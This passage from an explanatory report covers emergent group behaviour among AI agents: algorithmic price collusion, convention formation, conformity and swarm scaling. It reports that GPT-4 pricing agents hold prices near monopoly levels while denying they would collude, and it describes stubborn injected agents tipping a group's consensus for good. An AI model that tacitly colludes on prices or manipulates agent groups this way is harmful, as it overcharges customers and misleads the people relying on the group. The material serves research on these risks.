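Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each program with an opponent that would charge a high price until someone undercut it, and the competitive price forever afterwards. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut this opponent and ended the cooperation for good. The programs hadn't learned a proper punishment rule, even though their tables were large enough to hold one, as the researchers showed by building two such rules by hand.

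Finally, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether undercutting is profitable. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy lost money in 92% of pairs, much as in the original experiment. But a program does not have to return to its old strategy, and they calculated that the best possible plan against each partner's fixed behaviour would raise profits by 17.5% on average. They think prices stay high because neither program ever tries the plans that would beat the other.

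This conflicts with an earlier finding by Calvano and colleagues that, in about half their sessions, each program was already playing a best response to the other at the prices they actually charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They think the earlier check missed plans with several steps because it considered one price change at a time. Their programs also trained under somewhat different rules. Under the original rules, the average gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%, but they tested only five pairs this way, too few to settle the matter.

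On balance, the high prices look more like a habit the two programs share than a threat each has learned to make. The habit does discourage the simplest kind of undercutting, so "failure to compete" does not fully describe it. Customers pay the same price in both cases, but the habit should be easier to disrupt. A new competitor would break it, at least until the programs adapted. Adapting took tens of thousands of periods in the original experiment. At five minutes per period, 30,000 periods would last about 15 weeks.

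### Language models as pricing agents

Language models avoid the main practical objection to Q-learning, its long training. A firm can describe its business to a model in ordinary words and ask for a price the same day. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that some companies, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have started to use generative AI for pricing.

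Fish and colleagues put two agents based on GPT-4 into the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions did not mention cooperation, retaliation, or the fact that the competitor was also a computer program.

The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The first added a reminder to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The second added that risky or aggressive experiments were allowed and that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Neither addition sounds like advice to fix prices, and an ordinary shopkeeper might write either one.

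Across 21 runs with each wording, both produced prices above the competitive level. The second wording led to an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 0.55. The first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with the first wording also answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more, so the hint about sales did not cause the difference.

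Agents with the first wording wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars, which might explain their high prices. But what a model writes may not be what drives its choices. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and recorded its next price. The price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a plan to undercut the competitor instead, it fell by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes in both cases, but that alone can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects. The effects were small, about 5% of the monopolist's markup, so concern about price wars probably explains only part of the high prices.

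Evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. With the first wording, when a competitor's price was 0.10 lower, an agent's price in the next period was only about 0.01 lower on average. With the second wording, the response was about a fifth of that. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with rewards and punishments, but such a small response would do little to deter a competitor from cutting its price. When they matched an agent that had the first wording with one that had the second, the agent with the second wording charged less and earned more. The agents may be keeping prices high to avoid a price war that their competitors would not start.

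Telling the agents that earlier profits were better than later ones did not bring prices down. In theory it should have lowered them, because a firm that cares less about the future has less to lose from retaliation. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. Agents given the instruction also wrote about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the model focus more on it.

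In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first wording. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain about 0.43. GPT-5.2 was less profitable than GPT-4 in this setting, but it still charged well above the competitive price. In separate work, Fish and others found the same tendency to varying degrees in models from Anthropic and Google.

Firms run by language models can also avoid competition by specialising. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which such firms chose how much of each of several products to sell. They divided the market without exchanging messages, each concentrating on different products.

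Asking a model whether it will collude is a poor safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no. That answer may be accurate if collusion means making an agreement, since the agents in the experiment never made one.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Real markets are harder to study because firms rarely say what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, overcame this problem in the German petrol market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and stations have had to report every price change to the authorities since 2013. Those reports give researchers a detailed record and let a station's software track competitors' prices almost as they change.

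Assad and colleagues treated a station as having adopted the software if its pricing suddenly changed in several ways within four weeks, for example if it began adjusting prices more often and responding faster to competitors. Most of these changes came in mid-2017, which is when the software became available, according to suppliers.

Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would. A brand's head office can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision to do so should not depend on who manages any one station.

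The effect depended on whether competitors also adopted the software. A 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues reports that margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode area. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre. The published version extends the finding to areas with three stations, where margins also rose only if all three adopted it.

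This pattern rules out some innocent explanations. If the software raised profits by predicting demand better, a station should have benefited even if its neighbour hadn't bought it. The increase is also similar to what earlier research found when petrol stations coordinated their prices.

The timing is consistent with learning, since margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. But the software can't have been learning from scratch as the Q-learning programs did. A station that changed its price ten times a day would make 3,650 changes in a year, compared with 850,000 periods in the simulation. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, note that the commercial software first trains on historical data, which could make learning much faster.

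Where both stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to follow each other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow increases. The Q-learning programs, by contrast, cut their prices after either kind of change. Immediate matching makes undercutting pointless, because the cheaper station has no time to attract extra customers. This response looks more like deterrence than anything Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in their simulated pairs.

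The weakest part of the study is that Assad and colleagues had to infer which stations used the software. They classified about 30% of stations as adopters in their draft and about 20% in the later version, which used different markers. The estimated average effect on margins rose from 9% to 15%. The estimate for areas where every station had adopted stayed close to 40%, which makes that estimate more convincing. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms involved.

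### What is emergent about the price

A useful way to test whether a high price is population-level emergence is to keep the pricing program the same and change its competitor. Removing all competitors would not test this, because a seller without competitors should charge the monopoly price anyway, as GPT-4 did when Fish and colleagues tried it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured how far Q-learning programs had moved prices from the competitive level, at 0, to the monopoly level, at 1. Trained programs scored 0.67 with the partners they had trained with, 0.13 with Q-learning programs they had not trained with, and 0.16 with opponents that followed fixed rules. The same program, a table of 3,375 numbers, therefore produced a high price or a nearly competitive one depending on its opponent. Neither program is instructed to charge a high price or can produce one alone, but two programs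 without any unusual ability are enough.

A trained pair also has the kind of short description that Krakauer and colleagues require. In nine cases out of ten, prices end up at the same resting place after any disturbance, so their destination can be predicted without following the pair through all 225 situations. But no similar shortcut is known for predicting, before training, which resting place a pair will reach. Identical programs in identical markets settled at different prices because their random experiments differed.

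The programs' owners still influence the price, because they decide how much future profits count and how long the programs explore. A firm that knows this research could choose settings that make a high price more likely, though high prices can also arise without anyone intending them.

With language models, it is harder to tell whether high prices come from the individual agents or from their interaction. An agent with the first wording charged less when its competitor had the second wording than when both had the first, so the competitor matters. But the model may also have already learned from business writing to avoid starting price wars, and Fish and colleagues could not trace the source of that tendency. Two agents could charge high prices mainly because each already has this tendency.

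The petrol stations come closest to a natural version of the test, since the software raised margins only when two neighbouring stations both used it. How the stations interacted remains unclear, because Assad and colleagues could not see which supplier any station used. If both bought their software from the same supplier, that supplier could have combined their data and steered both prices.

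## Shared conventions and conformity in populations of language-model agents

In a laboratory, researchers can build a population from copies of one language model and record every exchange, whereas those studying the German petrol stations could not watch how the software at neighbouring stations interacted. Most of these laboratory experiments examine whether a group reaches agreement without a leader and which option it settles on.

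### The naming game

The *naming game* is an established model of how a group could come to share a word for something. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play it. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each named a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed the results of its last five games and gave its aim as maximising its own points, but did not mention the wider population.

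Whole groups still came to name the same letter. With three of the four models tested, this took at most 15 rounds. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, which would not be expected if all were equally attractive. Individual preference partly explains this. When the list included the whole alphabet, groups settled on A because single agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start. But groups also favoured particular letters when single agents had no measurable preference.

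Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in a version with only two letters, Q and M. In its first game, an agent based on Llama 3.1 named M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from tossing a coin. In the second game, agents that had just won repeated their letter 99% of the time, and agents that had just lost switched 97% of the time. M's overall share was still about even, at 48.7%. By the third game it was 56.3%. The agents had started to treat the two letters differently after the same experience:

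| The agent's first two games | Names M again, if its last letter was M | Names Q again, if its last letter was Q |
|---|---|---|
| Lost with one letter, switched, lost again | 54.9% | 15.2% |
| Lost with one letter, switched, won | 100% | 99.6% |
| Won, then lost with the same letter | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Won twice with the same letter | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns. Nearly four fifths of the extra preference for M comes from the first row, where the agent has lost with both letters and has no good reason to prefer either. Once M is slightly more common, agents that name it win more often and repeat it, so its lead grows. None of the four models showed a preference in its first game with these two letters, but groups of agents running each model came to favour one letter.

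This counts as population-level emergence if testing an agent alone means testing it without a history. A tester who invented the right history could find the difference in a single agent, as the table shows. But the tester would need to know which histories to try, and in the game those histories come from other agents.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents it takes to change a group's letter. They filled every agent's memory with successful games using one letter, then added agents that always named the other. In laboratory experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group started with. Groups based on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

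### Larger groups make the bias more certain

A group of 24 is small compared with the number of copies a company could run. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the two-word game to many thousands of agents. Querying a model for every move would have cost too much, so they recorded each model's probabilities after every possible history and ran the game from those numbers. This was feasible because an agent that remembers five games can have only 1,365 different histories. Smaller runs with the actual models gave closely matching results.

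When the word pairs had social meaning, interaction changed the agents' preferences in several ways. Single agents based on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of 24 chose it even more often. Single agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Single agents of both models leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups more often settled on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies, but groups chose "her" with two of the models and "his" with the other two.

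Larger groups made these outcomes more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs as the group grew through four sizes. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

The reason resembles what happens with a slightly unfair coin. If each of nine agents names M with a probability of 56.3%, M has a majority 65% of the time. With 999 agents, it almost always does. In a small group, a few lucky games early on can carry either word to victory. In a large group the luck averages out, and what remains is the small difference in how agents respond to their histories. (Two word pairs were exceptions for Llama 3.1, whose large groups never agreed on either word.)

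A developer who tested ten small groups might see both words win and conclude that the system was fair, although a large group of the same agents would choose the same word every time. Group size also affects the direction of the bias. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents reversed the preference for "straight" only with at least six members.

### Agents that see everyone's choice

In the naming game, an agent learns about the group one partner at a time. De Marzo and colleagues instead showed each agent a list of all its "friends" under random names, with the opinion each supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The opinions were meaningless letters, and the researchers kept swapping the labels to cancel any preference for a particular letter. The group started evenly split, and agents updated one at a time. They had no memory and no reward for agreeing, and the list left out their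 own current opinion.

The agents' choices roughly followed the majority-copying rule described earlier. Under that rule, an agent picks the first option with probability ½[tanh(βm) + 1], where m is that option's lead and β is the majority force, and a majority can last only if β is above 1. Researchers can estimate β by showing a model lists with different leads, counting its answers and fitting the curve to the counts.

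In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement in all 20 runs, after about ten updates per agent. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

For most of the models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for full agreement rose. The needed β rises because, under the formula, an agent still picks B with probability ½[1 − tanh(β)] even when everyone else backs A. This probability is close to e^(−2β) when β is large, so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number is 1 when β is half the natural logarithm of N, the threshold for full agreement given earlier. The threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents and 2.2 for 80.

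Groups could agree only up to the size at which the falling β met this rising requirement. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. *Science Advances* published the final version of the study in 2026, and *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports the same limits from it.

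De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the 150 to 300 people thought to be the limit for informal human groups. Öz advises caution about the comparison, because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices.

At the limit, a group of 80 GPT-4o agents still agrees almost completely, with about one dissenter on average. Full agreement matters if a group has to act as one. In one simulation, De Marzo and colleagues made a group of 150 Llama 3 agents split whenever its members disagreed, until only small groups remained. But for many harms, the point at which a group gains a lasting majority matters much more than when it loses its last dissenter. A market, for example, can crash when 79 of 80 traders sell.

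### A limit on counting

The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier. Itkin repeated the measurement in 2026 with the same prompt and some newer models:

| Model | Majority force as the group grows | Group size at which β falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | falls | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | falls slowly | about 1,600 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | falls | about 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-chat | stays near 1.9 | none |
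| GLM-5.2 | stays at its maximum | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | stays at its maximum | none |

These sizes are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Itkin looked for the group size at which any lasting majority disappears, while De Marzo and colleagues looked for the size at which full agreement does. For example, with DeepSeek's β of 1.9, a group would stop reaching full agreement at about 45 agents, yet about 97% of its members would back the same option at any group size. Itkin also warns that his method overestimates β in small groups.

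Itkin attributes the limit to some models reading long lists badly. Every model he tested recognised a strong majority at any group size, but when the majority was weak, some models became less likely to follow it as the list grew longer. When he added the totals for each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, its majority force stopped falling and the limit disappeared.

This is good evidence that the limit does not come from the group's dynamics. The evidence that GPT-4o can't read the list is weaker. When Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common, its answers did not get worse as the list got longer. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found no major difference in simple counting tasks, so they linked the fall in β to the social setting and the prompt. Both sets of results make sense if GPT-4o can work out the totals when asked for them but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its own opinion.

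*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) also measured newer models in groups of 20 to 500. For GPT-5 mini, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, β stayed level or rose slightly as the group grew. The critical group size therefore seems to be a weakness of some older models, and developers shouldn't count on a large group of agents to break up by itself.

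### How a group gets stuck on a view its members do not prefer

Meaningless letters make conformity easy to measure, but agents in use will often have a preference. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real options, from "pizza" and "pasta" to "gun control" and "gun rights", and tested nine models. They fitted the answers with

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where h is the agent's *bias*, positive if it prefers the first option. The bias works like a head start. If h is 0.2, the second option needs a lead of 0.2 among the other agents, a split of 60 to 40, before the agent is equally likely to choose either.

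Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly split list picks its preferred option, A, 69% of the time. If everyone else backs B, it picks A only 4% of the time. The outcome in a large group therefore depends on how many members start on each option. If fewer than about 72% begin on B, nearly everyone ends up on A. If more than 72% begin on B, the group settles with about 94% on B, even though every member leans towards A.

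A strong enough bias makes this impossible, because the group then returns to the preferred option from any starting point. The limit on h is

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The stronger the majority force, the stronger the preference a group can override:

| β | Largest bias that a group can override | How often such an agent picks its preferred option from an evenly split list |
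|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who tests agents individually. An agent that picks the preferred option 998 times in 1,000 would pass most tests, but a group of such agents could still get stuck on the other option.

The experiments matched this account. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on "gender self-identification". When 35 of the 50 started on "biological sex classification", some runs ended on each option. When 45 did, virtually all runs ended on "biological sex classification". With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model ended on "renewable energy" from every starting point. More than 60% of the option pairs fell in the range where Gemma 3 27B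 groups could get stuck, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

Outsiders can change a group's choice by pushing it past the tipping point, and the change can last after they leave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 agents that always chose "biological sex classification" to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group stayed on that option. On renewable energy, they added 225 agents arguing for the alternative, but the group returned to its original choice after those agents were removed. In some other cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it. The agents have no memory between updates, so the only trace of the attack is the list of opinions they show each other.

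The paper calls the result "collective misalignment", which sounds too alarming for some of the cases. The term covers any group that settles on the opposite of its usual choice, and many of the pairs are political disputes or matters of taste. The bias h estimates what an agent would choose alone, but it is inferred from agents' answers to lists of other agents' opinions rather than tested directly. Rewording the prompt moved some pairs into or out of the range where groups get stuck. A group that starts evenly split goes to its preferred option, so it gets stuck on the other one only if something pushes it there first.

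That push can occur without an attack, because the formula depends on the lead an agent sees, whether or not that lead is real. For example, agents might join a discussion in which most of the early posts came from one source, or a few very active accounts might make a minority look like a majority.

### Influence or a shared answer

Agents can also agree without influencing each other. For example, 50 copies of a model can all agree that Paris is the capital of France because each already knows it. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) proposes testing for this by starting the same group from different average opinions and comparing where it finishes. If the agents are averaging each other's views, the final average depends on the starting one, but if the answer comes from the model itself, the final average is the same in every run.

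Yang asked groups of agents how much of the Earth is covered by water, with answers from 0 to 100. Groups based on Qwen 3.7 Max finished at 71, the model's own answer, whether their starting average was 15 or 90. Groups based on DeepSeek V4 Pro or Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed close to their starting average. On debatable subjects such as remote work, all four models Yang tested averaged the opinions in the group.

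In an influential 2023 experiment, Chuang and colleagues attributed consensus among language models to an inherent bias towards accuracy. Yang argues that the experiment mixed cases where the models averaged their views on debatable claims with cases where they shared an answer on settled ones.

However, real influence is not necessarily the better outcome. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points less convinced than they started, but their consensus was an artefact by Yang's test. The Gemini groups passed the test, which means a group that started out believing the Earth is flat kept believing it.

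Preferences that the agents already shared cannot explain the main results on conventions. De Marzo and colleagues swapped the labels in their first experiment so that any bias toward one letter would cancel out. In the naming game, some groups settled on the word that their members were initially less likely to choose, the opposite of what a shared preference would produce.

Yang's measurements raise doubts about the word "conformity". He changed one neighbour's stated opinion and measured how far an agent's own answer moved. Claude Opus 4.8's answer moved 0.15 points for every point of change, and DeepSeek's moved 0.43. But a number not attributed to any person or agent had almost the same effect. The models may be treating other agents' opinions as evidence, without anything like a wish to fit in. The group can get stuck in either case, but the remedy may differ. If the models are treating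 opinions as evidence, telling them that the other opinions come from copies of the same model might help, because a hundred copies provide far less independent evidence than a hundred people.

### Whether the shape of the network matters

In most of these experiments, any agent can meet or see any other, but real agents will usually deal with only some of the others. Classical theories of consensus assume that agents repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours' and that better-connected networks agree faster.

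Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested the assumption that agents average their own opinions with their peers' on eight small open models with up to 9 billion parameters. He gave each model a chat history in which it had apparently already stated its confidence in a claim, then showed it a peer's opinion and measured its new confidence. The 73,080 measurements included 2,520 controls without a peer's opinion. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of the new answers fell outside the range between the planted opinion and the peer's. When the two opinions were far apart, between 5% and 24% of the answers moved away from the peer's.

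Small shifts of this kind add up. Dhayalkar fitted a rule to each model's answers and simulated 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. With the rules from four of the eight models, most populations came to believe false claims. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average belief. In his groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

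The title overstates how much the connectivity result contradicts classical theory. In the simplest classical model, the final average equals the starting average whatever the network looks like, and connectivity affects only how fast the agents get there. That theory therefore predicts that connectivity will have no effect on the final average. But with several of the language models, the starting average also had almost no effect on the final average, which does contradict the theory.

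In Yang's experiments, the network did affect how closely agents came to agree. Groups of six Claude or GPT agents discussed a question on which they began far apart. When each agent could see two others, their final opinions were still about 35 points apart. The gap was about 8 points with four neighbours, and 5 or less when everyone saw everyone. The two studies are consistent if the model mostly determines which opinion a group moves towards and the network determines how close together its members are after a given time. A sparse network may then only briefly delay agreement among agents that act every few seconds, but it could determine whether agents that have to decide something today decide as a bloc.

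The two papers disagree on whether agents push each other's opinions apart. Yang found no such tendency in five leading models, even when an agent with strong opinions faced a hostile neighbour. Dhayalkar found it in all eight models he tested, but these were much smaller, and he measured their confidence from internal probabilities instead of stated opinions. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

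Committed minorities also had a different effect in Dhayalkar's simulations than in the naming game, where 2% was sometimes enough to convert everyone. In the simulations, agents that never changed their minds moved the average belief by at most 0.15 when they made up 10% of the population. Mostly they prevented agreement. With the rule fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of populations that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0%. Agents in the naming game earned points for matching their partners, whichever letter they used, whereas Dhayalkar's agents were judging whether a claim was true. A small committed group may therefore change an arbitrary convention, such as a format or a default supplier, more easily than a belief about the world.

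### What the experiments leave out

These populations don't resemble groups of agents doing a job. Agents in the list experiments remember nothing, and agents in the naming game remember five games. Memory could make them harder to sway. When Itkin gave DeepSeek a record of earlier interactions, the newest interaction shifted DeepSeek's attitude by about 0.27 of the gap between the two positions, compared with about 0.42 in a separate estimate of how strongly it responds. The earlier interactions also had some effect, but it faded after the first few.

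The agents also have nothing real at stake, since they earn only points in a prompt and lose no money or customers if they follow the majority to a wrong answer. They cannot use tools to check whether the majority is right. Öz adds that the agents in the experiment with meaningless options all had the same information. De Marzo told her that the results show one basic ingredient of coordination, not that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

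Most of the agents also had to answer with little or no reasoning. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues switched off reasoning where they could, and set GPT-5 mini to use as little as possible. Deployed agents often reason before they act, and this can change how a population behaves. In Itkin's version of the EconAgent economy, asking the model to reason first strengthened the correlation between unemployment and inflation from −0.43 to −0.73. These experiments don't show whether reasoning would make agents notice that a majority is wrong or give them better arguments for joining it.

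Every group consisted of copies of a single model. Agents belonging to different companies would run on different models, follow different instructions and sometimes gain from disagreeing. Ashery and colleagues name mixed populations as a subject for future work. Mixing might weaken a bias that only one model has, but it would do less against a bias that the models share. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned in the same direction across the 100 pairs of options they tested.

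Of the missing features, only conversation has been tested with some direct evidence. In Yang's discussions, six agents wrote out their views in ordinary language instead of giving a number or a letter. DeepSeek had moved furthest towards a single neighbour's number in the simple test, but it hardly moved in response to a group's written arguments, and its groups stayed divided. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had moved least in the simple test, but their groups came closest to agreement. A developer who used the simple test to choose a model that resists group pressure would therefore have picked one of the two models whose groups agreed most.

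## How to tell an effect of interaction from an ability of the agents

Tests of single agents can miss group effects, but people also sometimes credit a group with what one member could have done alone. Three experiments help to distinguish group effects from individual abilities.

In an *equal-budget test*, one agent gets everything the group had, including its tools, information and total number of tokens. If it does as well as the group, interaction wasn't necessary.

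In a *rewiring test*, the experimenter keeps the agents the same but changes how they interact, for example by blocking messages or letting each agent see fewer of the others. If the effect disappears, it depended on interaction. In the naming game, an agent without partners never acquires the history of wins and losses that biases it towards one letter.

In a *model-swap test*, the experimenter replaces the agents' model with a weaker or stronger one and keeps the way they interact the same. If the effect still appears with a weak model, it does not require highly capable agents.

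One of these tests alone seldom settles the matter, because interaction and ability can reinforce each other. Suppose that a group's success rates on some task were:

| | Agents work separately | Agents share their findings |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 12% |
| Stronger model | 30% | 70% |

Sharing adds 2 points with the weaker model, and switching to the stronger model adds 20 points when the agents work separately. Making both changes adds 60. The other 38 points depend on both changes together, so they can't be divided between interaction and the ability of the model. A researcher who tested sharing only with the weaker model would conclude that sharing hardly matters.

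InfoQ's *Google Publishes Scaling Principles for Agentic Architectures* (2026) describes a framework from Google and MIT for predicting how well a multi-agent system will perform. Its separate inputs include the underlying model's general ability, a single agent's score, the number of agents and the number of tools.

### What counts as an equal budget

Ten agents that never communicate are more likely than one to solve a problem at least once. A *swarm*, a group of agents working on a shared task, can therefore look better than one agent because it makes more attempts. *s³* (2026), which presents a method for training swarms, warns that their advantage can shrink or vanish when budgets are equal.

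The swarms in that study still had an advantage after a correction of this kind. Each swarm was a team of copies of one model, trained to cooperate without assigned roles or a fixed communication pattern. The teams did better than the best answer from the same number of separate agents with equal training budgets and token allowances.

This is good evidence that interaction helped, with two qualifications. One of the tasks split private information among the members, so it required communication by design. Also, the interacting agents were compared with many separate agents, but a single agent that works many times as long may be a stronger baseline because it can build on its own earlier findings.

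### Information that only the group carries

All three tests require running the agents again under different conditions. A statistical approach can instead start from a record of what each agent did. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looks for information that is present in the group's behaviour as a whole but not in any one member's.

Two coins show the idea. Suppose that two people each toss a coin and a third wants to know whether the results match. Seeing one coin doesn't help her, because the chance of a match is still one half. Seeing both gives her the full answer. Information that exists only in the combination is called *synergy*. The opposite is *redundancy*. If two people repeat the same weather forecast, hearing either one is as good as hearing both. A method called *partial information decomposition* divides what A and B together reveal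 about an outcome into four parts:

total information = only in A + only in B + in either one (redundancy) + only in the combination (synergy)

To study a group over time, a researcher can use its later behaviour as the outcome. Synergy then means the agents' combined past predicts this behaviour better than their separate histories do.

Riedl applied this to a guessing game. Each of ten agents named a number, and the group learned only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents did not know how many others there were or what they had guessed. The game is hard for agents that all react alike. If the target is 250 and the total is 300, ten agents that each lower their guess by 10 will overshoot to 200. The group does better if some agents change their guesses and others repeat theirs.

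The groups played with three kinds of prompt: a plain one, one that gave each agent a persona, and one that also told the agents to think about what the others might do. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reviews the results. Groups with the plain prompt showed strong synergy over time, but their members were poorly aligned with each other. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did. The groups needed members that played different parts and still pursued the same goal.

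A high synergy score therefore doesn't prove that the agents work together usefully, or even that they interact. The two coins never affected each other, yet you have to see both to know whether they match. Using later behaviour as the outcome reduces this problem, but an unrecorded influence could still create a misleading pattern. The instruction to think about the others also changes each agent as well as how the group interacts, so the experiment is not a clean test of rewiring.

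### Many copies of one model on one task

It is difficult to tell whether a swarm's performance comes from interaction, because its members are often capable enough to attempt the whole task alone. The philosopher Toby Ord regards swarms as a form of *inference scaling*, which means spending more computation when a model is used instead of when it is trained. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes his finding that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each member used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time.

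A swarm like this fails the equal-budget test if tokens are the budget, since half of its tokens bring no benefit. The waste grows with size. Ord estimates that ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as many tokens for a single agent. He writes this as 10^λ, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. The result for four agents fits the lower figure, since 4^0.5 is 2. If the same rule holds for larger swarms, the waste becomes very large:

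| Agents in the swarm | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens | Share of the swarm's tokens wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 2.6 times | 34–50% |
| 10 | 3.2 to 5 times | 50–68% |
| 100 | 10 to 25 times | 75–90% |
| 10,000 | 100 to 630 times | 94–99% |

Economists call this kind of loss "stepping on toes", because people on a large project get in each other's way. The order of the work also limits a swarm. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. If a task would take one agent 100 hours, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 40, even a million equally fast agents would need at least 40 hours.

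Naam (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He argues that extra agents mostly add speed, while their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may level off, though he says there is less experimental data than he would like. Clark is more optimistic and expects larger returns as developers learn to make agents coordinate. Ord thinks that λ is high enough, even with the waste, for swarms to make an intelligence explosion (a runaway cycle of AI improving AI) more likely.

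A large enough gain in speed can matter as much as a new ability. Many people credit a large swarm, reportedly of 10,000 agents, with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By Ord's rule, such a swarm is equivalent to giving one agent 100 to 630 times as many tokens. If the swarm worked for a week, one agent would need between 2 and 12 years to do the same work. That agent might be able to solve the problem in principle, but nobody would run it for that long.

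A single agent might also lose track of the work. According to Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, it has to work through every detail of a large task while keeping the wider goal in its context, the text it can take into account at once. Cursor's swarms divide the task among worker agents, which generally run on faster and cheaper models.

Researchers therefore learn more from an equal-budget test if they run it twice, once with equal tokens and once with equal time. A swarm that wins only with equal time is faster, while one that also wins with equal tokens has gained something from working as a group.

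Coordination is becoming an ability of the model. Epoch AI notes that developers often build fixed roles into multi-agent systems, but it expects developers to train future agents to work together. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to design organisations of agents much as they design companies, but now thinks he was wrong because AI can learn to organise work too. This makes a model-swap test harder to interpret, because if a stronger model also divides the work differently, swapping it in changes the interaction as well as the agents.

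### A faulty program and a shared mistake

Automated systems can do great damage without either kind of emergence. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight order-handling servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades.

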